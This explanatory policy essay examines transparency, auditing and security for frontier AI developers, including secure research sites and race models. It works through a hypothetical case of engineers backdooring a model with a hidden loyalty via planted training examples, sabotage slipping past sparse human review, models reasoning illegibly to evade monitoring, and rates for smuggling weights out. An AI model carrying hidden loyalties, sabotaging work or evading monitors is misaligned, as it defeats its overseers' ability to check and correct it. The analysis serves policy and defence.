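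Davidson and his co-authors want developers to publish the rules their models follow, including rules against helping anyone seize power. They also want developers to share information about what their systems can do and how they use their computing power, and to let auditors look for hidden loyalties. Reading the published rules wouldn't be enough to find a hidden loyalty, because nobody writes one into a public document, but auditors can compare the training with those rules.

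### Finding one in the training records

Suppose the founder of Cedar, the hypothetical developer, persuades two engineers to make the next model favour him. They write 5,000 training examples in which the model quietly protects him when someone asks it to look into a dispute over control of the company. They add these to the 2 million examples in the final phase of training, a month before an outside auditor arrives.

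| Record | What the auditor can do with it | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Compare it with the number of chips and the dates | Nearly any hidden loyalty |
| Every training example, and who or what wrote it | Read a random sample and trace odd examples to their source | Examples that look innocent one at a time |
| Scoring rules for rewarded behaviour | Check them against the published specification | A biased judge that applies fair rules |
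| Saved copies of the model during training | Repeat a stretch of training and compare the results | Tampering in a stretch nobody repeats |
| A digital fingerprint of the model in use | Confirm that it is the model the auditor examined | Secret instructions that the company adds later |

Computing power, the figure regulators ask about most, is useless here. Training takes about six operations per parameter (each of the numbers that make up the weights) for every token. If the model has a trillion parameters and each example is 2,000 tokens long, the secret examples use

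6 × 10^12 × 5,000 × 2,000 = 6 × 10^19 operations.

If the main training run took 2 × 10^27 operations, that is 0.000003% of it, far too little to show up in the totals.

Reading the examples works better. The secret ones make up 0.25% of the final phase, so an auditor who reads 1,000 at random will come across at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.9975^1,000 ≈ 92%.

She then has to recognise it. One example in which the model declines to accuse an executive on thin evidence might look like courtesy. Forty such examples, all about the same executive and all written by the same two engineers, would look like an attempt to protect that executive. The record of authors matters because it helps her see this pattern.

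If the engineers leave the 5,000 examples out of the records, the auditor can retrain the copy of the model that Cedar saved before the final phase, using only the declared examples, and compare the result with the model in use. This requires the original order of the examples and some allowance for small differences between machines, but it takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the main run. The check fails if the engineers can edit the records afterwards, so Cedar would have to deposit fingerprints of its data and saved models with someone outside the company during training.

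None of this has to be public. An auditor with the full records would be more likely to find the loyalty than people reading a system card. Public readers are still better placed to ask why nobody has hired an auditor.

### The case for secrecy

Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would lead to an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety. He changed his mind because he now believes companies are racing about as hard as they can anyway.

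Publicity may not make rivals try much harder if they are already trying their hardest, but it could also show them what to try. One commenter on a forum copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that published metrics, access to internal models and talkative employees would point competitors towards the right research, help them raise money and make distillation easier. The commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how much this would speed competitors up, but nobody in the thread gave an estimate.

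Even the claim about effort looks less certain than it did in 2025. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If companies do sometimes slow down, they could decide not to after hearing of a rival's breakthrough.

Another commenter suspected that the companies that take security seriously also spend the most on safety. These companies would lose the most from forced disclosure, because careless companies have already leaked much of what they know. The commenter was broadly sympathetic to transparency, but estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make companies spend their safety money worse.

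On hostile states, Kokotajlo replies that China's government will probably know what is going on whether or not the American public does. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the best models than the American government has.

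This reply is good for China but weaker for everybody else, since a criminal group or a small country can't do what Soviet intelligence did. It also justifies some disclosures better than others. A foreign government learns little of use from hearing that a model passed a certain test or from reading why a company thinks the model is safe, but it might learn a great deal from a description of how the company trained the model. Kokotajlo's proposals mostly avoid the riskier kind of disclosure. He wants companies to publish their internal models' test scores and an up-to-date safety case, and to let staff criticise that safety case in public without asking permission.

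His boldest proposal is to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model a company is still using internally. A commenter worried about misuse, since companies don't give even academics versions of their models without safeguards. Others answered that monitoring 10,000 people is manageable, and the commenter came to accept that staff could read about one in a thousand conversations with AI's help. But 10,000 is a lot of people to vet, and Anthropic had trouble keeping unauthorised users out of Mythos Preview when the model had about 50 partner organisations.

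Publicity might also prompt the government to take over. A commenter argued that if a company tells the president about AGI, the power goes to the president, and if it tells everyone, the government notices and takes control anyway. On this view, there is no reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity, so telling the public can't let the public decide. Another commenter hoped that a well-meaning developer would keep the White House out for the last week or two and make the final choices itself.

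June's shutdown makes the fear of political interference reasonable. But secrecy is a poor defence if the White House will know anyway, as Kokotajlo expects. It would then mainly keep the information from Congress, the courts and voters, who might object to a seizure. The plan to rely on a well-meaning developer has a bigger flaw, because a founder who intended to build a hidden loyalty into the AI would ask for the same trust.

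Finally, there may be no sudden secret leap. One commenter thought progress was so predictable that outsiders could guess what a company 3 to 9 months ahead had improved, such as memory or the ability to work on longer tasks. Recent history casts some doubt on this, since outsiders could measure the early 2026 speed-up in pretraining only after OpenAI published its figures in November.

How much a secret lead matters depends on how much AI speeds up research. At one and a half times the normal pace, as in the coding example, six months of secret work would produce nine months of ordinary progress. A rival or regulator could probably cope with that. At ten times the normal pace, the same six months would produce five years of progress. The companies' published figures don't rule out either pace for 2028, which is a good reason to want better figures.

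### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In October 2026, ARI proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). It had set out a scheme of this kind in August in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. The scheme would cover developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

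ARI borrowed the design from American securities law. Each developer would send the federal government a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research. The reports would rely mainly on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used by AI working without supervision, supplemented by companies' own estimates, such as researcher hours saved. A developer could be penalized for a knowingly false filing, but never on the basis of a truthful filing alone.

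A company can report what share of its chips ran unsupervised agents without having to define recursive self-improvement, a problem for proposals to ban or pause it. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and doubts that anyone could enforce a ban without a clear definition. The four-day reports raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide which changes are "material".

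The most useful part may be the questions about human oversight. Companies would report what share of the AI's work a person examines, and whether reviewers have the time and information to judge it. Suppose agents make 200,000 changes to Cedar's code in a week, ten of them are sabotage, and staff examine a random 1%. The chance that anyone even looks at one of the ten is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10%.

If 20 people share those 2,000 reviews over a 40-hour week, they have 24 minutes for each change. The company could truthfully say that humans review its AI's work, but the statement would be quite misleading.

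The scheme addresses only some of Kokotajlo's worries. It would give the government facts that companies now keep to themselves, but most of the filings would go to a small group of officials in the executive branch, who are among the people he expects to know the secret already. ARI would require public summaries only about safety, evaluation and oversight, plus a yearly government report that combines the companies' data. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock and Mehta, 2026) offers a framework that developers could use for both private reports and public documents such as system cards, so more of the information could be made public. Sending the full filings to a few members of Congress from both parties would also help, and would reveal little to rivals.

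Somebody also has to read them. CAISI, an obvious candidate, gets $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends at least $84 million. A new law would probably need either Trump's signature or 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override his veto, which Wiblin thinks will be hard to get.

Even a well-funded reader wouldn't find Cedar's 5,000 examples in quarterly figures on computing power. ARI's plan lets the government examine a developer's internal records when a filing looks suspicious, but Cedar's filing would look normal. To find the loyalty, an examiner would need the right to inspect training records at random.

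## Development sites that outsiders can partly see into

An examiner inspecting Cedar's training records would work near the files and methods that foreign spies most want to steal. A semi-transparent development site is meant to let her do this work, with a separate decision about whether each kind of information may leave the site.

### Large files and small ideas

Weights are easier to guard than most digital secrets because they take up so much space. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fill two terabytes. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise a file that large or read it out over the phone. It is also hard to copy it out of a data center unnoticed, and a developer can keep the weights on a small number of well-guarded machines.

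Algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how hard it is to steal. Attention, the central mechanism in today's language models, is simple enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Experts in the study rated spies and careless staff as a serious threat at every level of attacker, from amateurs to states.

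Thieves also gain different things from weights and methods. Stolen weights work at once, but they are only one model, and better ones soon replace it. A stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone who stole two years' worth of methods could match a model using

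(1/2)^(24/8) = 1/8

of the computing power. Weights also reveal some of the methods behind them, so a developer can't protect its methods without protecting its weights too.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), also written for RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added a matching scale for methods.

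| Level | Attacker it should stop | What protecting methods requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Good industry practice |
| 3 | Organised criminals and disloyal staff | Formal classification of secrets, separate networks, checks on suppliers |
| 4 | A leading cyber power's ordinary operations | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, limits on travel and communication |
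| 5 | The same power's top-priority operations | A stricter version of level 4 |

The top two levels would change how everyone at the company works. A researcher might be unable to work from home, attend a conference or discuss a problem with a colleague on another team. Companies may also need the government's help with some measures, such as vetting.

Even level 5 security may not stop a top-priority operation by the most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

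Outsiders can't say exactly how close developers are to level 5, because developers don't publish their levels. In May 2025, a speaker in *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, said some researchers still kept weights on their laptops. Anthropic tightened its security that month but did not claim it could stop a state that specifically targeted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already take the steps that levels 1 and 2 require for methods, and could start on level 3 now. Most developers are therefore probably around level 2 or 3.

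Any site that needs level 5 relies on security that probably doesn't exist yet and is at least two years away even if the work goes well. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026, updated in June) aims for 2028 or 2029, and starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, wants a national effort to reach it.

### Four designs from AI 2040

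The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others published in July 2026, contains the most detailed designs for these sites. *AI 2040* is a story about what governments should do, and it describes its plan, Plan A, as "the least bad plan we currently know of" (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and they delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Each government must be able to see how the other's companies use their chips. The four designs differ in how much everyone else can see.

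| Design | Who may enter | What may leave | Who audits | Share of methods leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Company researchers, and anyone who buys computing time there | Nearly all methods, code and results, but not weights or some of the data | American and Chinese auditors, plus the public | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who come and go | Weights bound for the data centers that serve customers, reports both governments have approved, and the people themselves | American and Chinese auditors on site | About 47% |
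| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who must stay | Only the weights bound for those data centers | Auditors on site, who can't report details | About 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Inspectors, since no research takes place | Nothing new | Inspectors who check declared chips | No new methods to leak |

The percentages are guesses that the authors call very rough. They say they aren't security experts and invite people who are to make better estimates. The figure for total transparency is below 100% because some progress comes from better training data, much of which would remain inside. The authors don't expect even a sealed site to keep everything in.

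If these guesses are about right, filtered transparency is a rather poor trade-off. It gives up most public scrutiny but reduces leaks by only 20 percentage points, because researchers still go home each evening knowing the methods. Sealing the site would reduce leaks by another 33 points, but the staff would have to live there, largely cut off from the outside. The public would also have to trust the auditors almost completely, since the auditors could tell them very little.

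A ban removes the need to watch research, because inspectors only have to find the chips and make sure nobody is using them for large experiments. But people would still know the existing methods, and a hidden project would gain a bigger advantage if everyone else had stopped.

### How the preferred design works

The authors recommend total research transparency, which requires two kinds of data center. Research sites are for training and experiments, while inference sites run finished models for customers. Anyone can send requests to an inference site, but only verified answers from approved models may leave it.

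A research site is a campus where several companies own and run their own data centers. Auditors and monitoring devices from both governments make sure that each company records what it does there. The records go into three databases:

- The closed database holds the weights, the numbers a model produces while it works, and some of the training data and settings. Nobody can read it directly, including the company's own researchers.
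- The internal open database holds everything else, such as code, instructions to models and the models' written reasoning. People on the site can read it.
- The public record holds everything that enters or leaves the site, including outsiders' questions and the answers they receive.

Suppose a safety researcher in Nairobi suspects that Cedar's half-trained model has started to deceive its testers. She buys computing time at the site and runs her own test on a saved copy of the model, without receiving the copy. She then has an AI inside the site search the internal database for similar cases and write her a two-page summary. The site strictly limits outgoing data, so she bids in an auction for the capacity to send the summary out. When the summary reaches her, it also goes into the public record, where Cedar's rivals can read it.

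The rules for using AI would depend on how dangerous the use is. Models that do AI research would stay on the research site under the tightest controls. Models working in dangerous fields, such as pathogen research or chip manufacturing, would run at inference sites, which would keep full logs. Guards would carry these logs to the research site for safety researchers to study. Companies could let customers use models for most other purposes without keeping logs, but only if the models were behind the frontier.

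The authors argue that total transparency nearly eliminates hidden loyalties, because anyone could follow the record of a model's training. This seems too optimistic, since some of the training data would be in the closed database. If Cedar's founder put his 5,000 examples there, nobody could read them. The site could prevent this by requiring companies to put all data from the final phase of training in the open database, or by having an AI trusted by outsiders search the closed one.

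### What one megabyte a second can protect

The authors would limit the data leaving for the public record to about one megabyte a second. A megabyte is a million bytes and a terabyte is a million megabytes, so sending one terabyte would take

1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

A full-length novel is about a megabyte of plain text, so the site could publish roughly one novel a second. The limit would hardly slow the release of methods and reports, but would greatly slow the theft of weights.

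A thief who used the whole allowance for 11.6 days would also attract attention, because other people would be bidding for the same allowance and everything sent would appear in the public record. Hiding the weights in ordinary traffic would work better, but if they made up 1% of the outgoing data, stealing a terabyte would take about 1,160 days, or more than three years. A thief willing to accept a lower-quality copy could compress the file to a quarter of its size and finish in about 290 days. If several campuses held the same model, each with its own allowance, the thief could also split the file between them.

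The limit doesn't apply to every way out. Finished weights are so large that they have to travel to the inference sites over a much faster connection. An insider might also walk out with a storage drive, or a competitor might train a model on the answers customers receive. The site would still need guards, searches, checks on the inference sites' outputs, and a rule that keeps staff away from the weights.

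### Poor regulation or a covert project

Kokotajlo and colleagues choose between the designs mainly by asking whether poor regulation or a covert project is the greater danger, and they worry more about poor regulation. More openness helps people notice bad rules and unsafe models, but it also gives better methods to anyone running a covert project.

They have a good argument for this. When officials have to decide whether a new method is too dangerous, most of the experts who have seen the evidence work for the company that wants to use the method. Rival companies would be tougher critics, but they too have an interest in opposing industry-wide rules. If the evidence were public, academics and charities could examine it, and judges could check whether a regulator had acted reasonably.

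*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) gives some first-hand support. When Cotra and her colleagues at METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI, they had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and could not ask something as basic as "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss all of them. When more people joined the discussion, they raised many new points.

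But the decision also depends on how much harm leaks would do. Suppose the chance of a disaster from poor regulation is 10% under total transparency, 15% under filtered transparency and 25% under algorithmic security. Let k be the chance of a disaster if a covert project obtained every method, and assume that this risk falls in proportion to the share that leaks. The total risks are then roughly

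total transparency: 10% + 0.67k

filtered transparency: 15% + 0.47k

algorithmic security: 25% + 0.14k.

If k is 10%, the totals are about 17%, 20% and 26%, so the paper's conclusion holds. If k is 40%, they are about 37%, 34% and 31%, and the order reverses. Filtered transparency is the best choice only when k is between 25% and about 30%. These probabilities are invented, but they show that someone could accept all the paper's leak estimates and still prefer a sealed site.

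The value of k depends heavily on how many chips a covert project could hide. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) gives the team's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research, about six times slower, with a range of 3.5 to 8 times. A hidden project with a tenth of the chips would therefore be much slower even if it had all the methods, which would give inspectors more time to find it. But the team's preferred design depends on the estimates they trust least, since Larsen says they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

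Plan A's main protection against leaks is to stop companies from developing dangerous new methods in the first place. Tom Davidson points out a problem with this in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, companies can research new methods but must publish them, and an international consortium then decides which are too dangerous to use. The world would build up a public collection of banned methods, along with far more chips, and a country that broke the agreement could start using all those methods almost at once.

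Such a country wouldn't need a covert project, because it could use its legal data centers. The plan is meant to deter this through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI chips if it was willing to lose its own. A simpler precaution would be to publish methods by default but withhold any that greatly reduce the computing power needed for dangerous models. Someone would have to identify those methods before they left the site, which would bring back some of the secrecy the plan is meant to avoid.

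### One international laboratory

Governments could put all frontier research in one laboratory instead of letting many companies work on shared campuses. Larsen lists a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might compete with his team's. Under that plan, an international project would develop the strongest models, and regulators would keep all other projects well behind.

A single laboratory would be easier to guard and audit, and member countries could watch the research without showing it to the public. But if its managers made a serious mistake, no other frontier project could show a better way. Whoever controlled the laboratory would also control the best AI in the world. *AI 2040* reduces this danger by helping dozens of companies in different countries catch up.

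CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is only partly comparable to an AI laboratory. Its founding agreement requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, which is fairly easy for a physics laboratory. An AI laboratory would have many more secrets that armies and companies wanted. If its scientists went home at the end of each visit, it would probably leak about as much as a site with filtered transparency.

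### A closed government project

A government could also run the research itself and let no other country see it. It could vet staff and supply the isolated buildings that the top security levels require. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends several internal checks for such a project, including a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each stage of development. The project would also prepare for stolen weights and for an attempt by insiders to seize power. These measures are sensible, but everyone carrying them out would work for the project, so most of the case against secret development would still apply.

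A government project might not be very secure either. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by the security company Gladstone AI, warns that such a project would inherit the weaknesses of today's supply chains. Parts from China might contain backdoors, most advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years. China would also be unable to see what the project was doing and might assume the worst. The designs in *AI 2040* would let Chinese auditors check, although the auditors might also spy.

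The United States could take a more cautious path before choosing any of these projects. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States extend its lead over China while developing technology for verifying future agreements. The lead would give the country more time and its negotiators more influence. A shared site would need much of the same verification technology, so developing it would be useful whichever arrangement governments eventually chose.

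### Whether two rivals would agree

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory regime with China the "linchpin" of the plan, but many readers doubt the two countries would create one. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Kokotajlo replied that his team had aimed at careful analysis rather than persuasion, and hoped others would turn that analysis into a more appealing plan.

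The authors expect opposition from the leading AI companies and from much of the American executive branch. Cotra likes the idea but calls it "a very tall order". Companies would lose extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She thinks the world will probably settle for a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan in more detail, arguing that it makes research visible without saying how countries would settle disagreements about it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. This alarms American regulators but not Chinese ones, and the two presidents shout at each other until they agree on a ban. The critic thinks neither country would let the other threaten its economy without clearer rules for resolving disputes.

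The same critic doubts that China would want the deal. China trails the United States in AI by perhaps eight months, but it leads in batteries, electricity, robots and many other industries, so it may not fear falling behind. One of the plan's authors replied that a smaller gap would make the United States more interested in a deal, and that the side that is behind generally has more reason to want one. He also argued that even a loosely defined agreement would improve on the current situation. That is probably true, but it doesn't address the worry that neither government would sign one.

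The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objects that a detailed scenario can seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* agrees that events will never unfold exactly as the scenario describes. A vivid story about a successful agreement does little to show that the agreement is likely. It is more useful for showing what the governments would have to decide.

Some of this could begin without China. Larsen suggests exploring a "domestic-first" version in which one country regulates its own companies and seeks an international agreement later if it needs one. The United States could build a single campus, test the databases and the limit on outgoing data, and let American auditors look for ways to cheat. It would then know much more about how secure the campus is before giving Chinese auditors access.

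### What could go wrong at the site

Total transparency could discourage useful safety research. If every result is public, a company may avoid experiments that might embarrass it, such as tests designed to provoke its model into misbehaving. The authors admit this and think that filtered transparency would discourage less research, because fewer people would see the results. But outsiders at a fully transparent site could pay to run the embarrassing tests themselves. The problem would be worst for research that needs the company's own expertise or more computing time than outsiders can afford.

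People who use AI would also become easier to watch. The critic of the deal notes that the plan would allow completely unlogged use on chips equivalent to only 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The limit for fully logged use would be a million times higher, equivalent to 100 billion H100s. In reply, the author said the plan would still work with much more unlogged use. Allowing more would let governments protect privacy better but leave investigators with fewer records of misuse.

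The security itself is untested. In the scenario, both countries become confident enough in their defences to start training stronger models again in January 2030. Even if the work on level 5 meets its target of 2028 or 2029, they would have little time before then to find out how well it works. Larsen says they could extend the pause if they weren't confident, but he lists as an open question whether anyone could tell early on that weights were safe from theft.

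All the designs depend on auditors, even the most public one. If Cedar ran an experiment on chips that the auditors hadn't found, the experiment wouldn't appear in the public record. Filtered transparency and algorithmic security depend on auditors more heavily, because a small group also has to judge whether the research is safe. Those people could be overworked, mistaken or under pressure from their own governments.

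Auditors may also have no good standard to apply. Cotra warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standard claims about this that an auditor could easily check. An auditor could confirm that Cedar's records were complete and still have little idea whether its model was safe. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop better standards. A company could begin publishing evidence about its own models before anyone builds a shared site.

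## What openness does to competition between developers

Whatever a company publishes about its models and methods also reaches its competitors, and people disagree about whether this makes companies race harder or eases the pressure. Bostrom argued that publishing research would make the race closer at its most dangerous stage. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project prefers a design in which nearly every method is published, and it thinks this would remove much of the reason to race.

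### Two opposed arguments

In Bostrom's analysis, developers differ in their algorithms, code, computing power and data. If they all publish their algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them, so more developers end up close to the front.

He then imagines that the leader has a working system but needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling it. The leader may not be able to do this work earlier, because the control method may depend on details of the finished system. A leader that is a year ahead can take the six months, but one that is two weeks ahead would lose its lead. A leader would also need a large lead to stay ahead while using a safe system that runs, in his example, a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A larger group of close rivals is also more likely to include a reckless one. If each rival independently has a 10% chance of going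 ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 27% with three rivals and 65% with ten.

The AI Futures Project thinks companies hurry because their main advantage over each other is better algorithms, so each wants to find the next improvement first. If every company had to publish its methods immediately, making a discovery would give a company little advantage over its rivals.

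Today's models write out much of their reasoning in words, which helps people monitor them. A company might get a stronger model by letting it reason in a form nobody can read. Each company now has a reason to research this, because a rival might already be doing so. Under full transparency, each company would see whether any rival had started, and would have to give away its own findings.

### Where the arguments part

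Both arguments assume that algorithms make up much of a leader's advantage. Suppose Cedar has twice as many chips as Birch and its methods get twice as much out of each chip, giving it four times the effective computing power. If Birch's effective computing power doubles every six months, Birch is 12 months behind. Once Cedar publishes its methods, Birch is six months behind, and the six months of safety work would use up Cedar's whole lead.

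But Cedar still has the lead it got by buying chips, and sharing methods gives it no reason to stop buying them. Cedar also keeps some reason to look for new methods, because Bostrom points out that a published idea can still reward its discoverer. Copying takes time, and the idea may raise the value of something only the discoverer owns, as when a mining company publishes a technique that works best on its own ore. A company with the most chips gains the most from a method that makes chips more productive. So if computing power matters more than algorithms, openness would do less of the harm Bostrom fears and less of the good the AI Futures Project hopes for.

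The arguments also assume different constraints on developers. Bostrom mostly considers developers who publish by choice or custom and can go as fast as they like. In *AI 2040*, governments limit the pace directly, and shared methods are a backup. A leader there can pause without losing its place, because the limit holds its rivals back too. But if one capable developer reads everyone's methods, publishes nothing and ignores the limit, Bostrom's argument applies again in full.

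*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents the case for sharing findings as an economic model, in which three laboratories compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger, so they race, taking 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They would take 69 months under a common rule that served their joint interest. If each published its findings immediately, they would choose this slower pace without a rule, because no laboratory could get ahead and each would bear all the danger that its research added.

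This shows the argument is coherent but doesn't provide independent evidence for it. Gan took the 18 months and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also says real companies would fall short of the ideal, since they publish late, keep some research private, and can't stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

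A company can also reveal its capabilities without revealing how it achieved them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled how this kind of knowledge affects a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), and several later models build on theirs.

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a number µ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

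A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, ability matters more than skimping on safety. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others will do.

Suppose there are two teams, Alder and Birch, with e = 1 and µ = 2. Alder's capability is 1.5 and Birch's is 1.1. Alder's actions depend on what the teams know.

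- If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, each chooses s = µ/2e = 1. Cutting corners would raise its chance of winning too little to justify the danger. Alder wins and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = capability/(1 + e). Alder chooses 0.75 and Birch 0.55. Alder wins, with a 25% risk of disaster.
- If both know both capabilities, Alder chooses s = gap/e = 0.4, and the risk is 60%.

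The last result is surprising. With s = 0.4, Alder scores 1.1, and Birch can match that only by dropping every precaution, which would guarantee a disaster. If Alder were any more careful, Birch could overtake it and still have some chance of success.

If Birch's capability had been 0.2, the gap would have been 1.3. Alder could have been completely safe if it had known this, but it would still have run the 25% risk if it had known only its own capability. Knowing a rival's capability therefore lowers the risk when teams are far apart and raises it when they are close. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have.

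| Teams | Hostility (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information increases the danger. Complete ignorance is safest in every row of the table, but real companies can't choose it because they constantly test their own models. They can choose between the last two columns, where companies know either only their own capability or everyone's, and the effect of the extra information on risk varies. With moderate hostility and a small range of capability, sharing this information with everyone lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

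The two arguments about sharing methods concern different terms in the rule for the public case, s = gap/e. Bostrom expects sharing to shrink the gap. The AI Futures Project expects it to make losing less bad, which would lower hostility, e. If sharing cuts the gap between Alder and Birch from 0.4 to 0.1 and their hostility stays at 1, Alder's safety falls from 0.4 to 0.1. If hostility also falls to 0.1, Alder can be completely safe. Sharing could plausibly lower hostility that much between two companies that mostly want each other's customers. It would have less effect on a company that fears what its rival would do with the AI, because that fear doesn't depend on who found the algorithm.

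The model simplifies by assuming that the team with the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that each team chooses its level of safety once, without reacting to the others. Later work changes each of these assumptions.

### Adding luck and time

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In their model a team that is ahead wins with probability

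1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 88% of the time if m is 10. Cutting corners gains a team less when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer.

Luck also affects whether public knowledge of capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In one set of simulations, with hostility at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. The paper suggests that races become more decisive as a technology matures, so disclosing capabilities would help early on and could hurt near the end.

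It is hard to say where AI is on this scale. Companies can predict a model's loss fairly well before training it, which suggests that effort pays off reliably and the race is decisive. But the leading company keeps changing, so a small lead doesn't seem to settle much yet.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to illustrate the danger of private knowledge. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. If the Soviet Union had shared its true numbers in a way Americans could believe, the American buildup might have been smaller. The case shows why it matters whether outsiders can check a company's claims about its AI models, though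 one case can't prove a theoretical model right.

Their paper also includes a version in which the losing team's carelessness adds to the risk. When hostility is high, this makes teams put less effort into safety, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests that this version is more realistic, since a research model caused harm even though no one had won the race.

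*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment. The danger of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, grows as the leading firm's capability gets further ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is small and hold back when it is large, because racing is then no longer in their interest. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

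Here openness about capabilities helps. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it releases a product, it can abandon the slower pace and build a large lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more tempting. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can't use information this way because they move only once. Real companies move repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably a better guide to disclosures that companies make every few months. However, the two firms in their model care only about profit and don't have to worry about a third firm that ignores the arrangement.

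People who are behind in a race may also act less calmly than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a simplified race and let them choose between safe and unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Company managers have more at stake and more advisers than the participants did, but the result is still a reason for caution about publishing rankings. A developer that learns it is behind may give up, as some models predict, or it may take more risks with safety to catch up.

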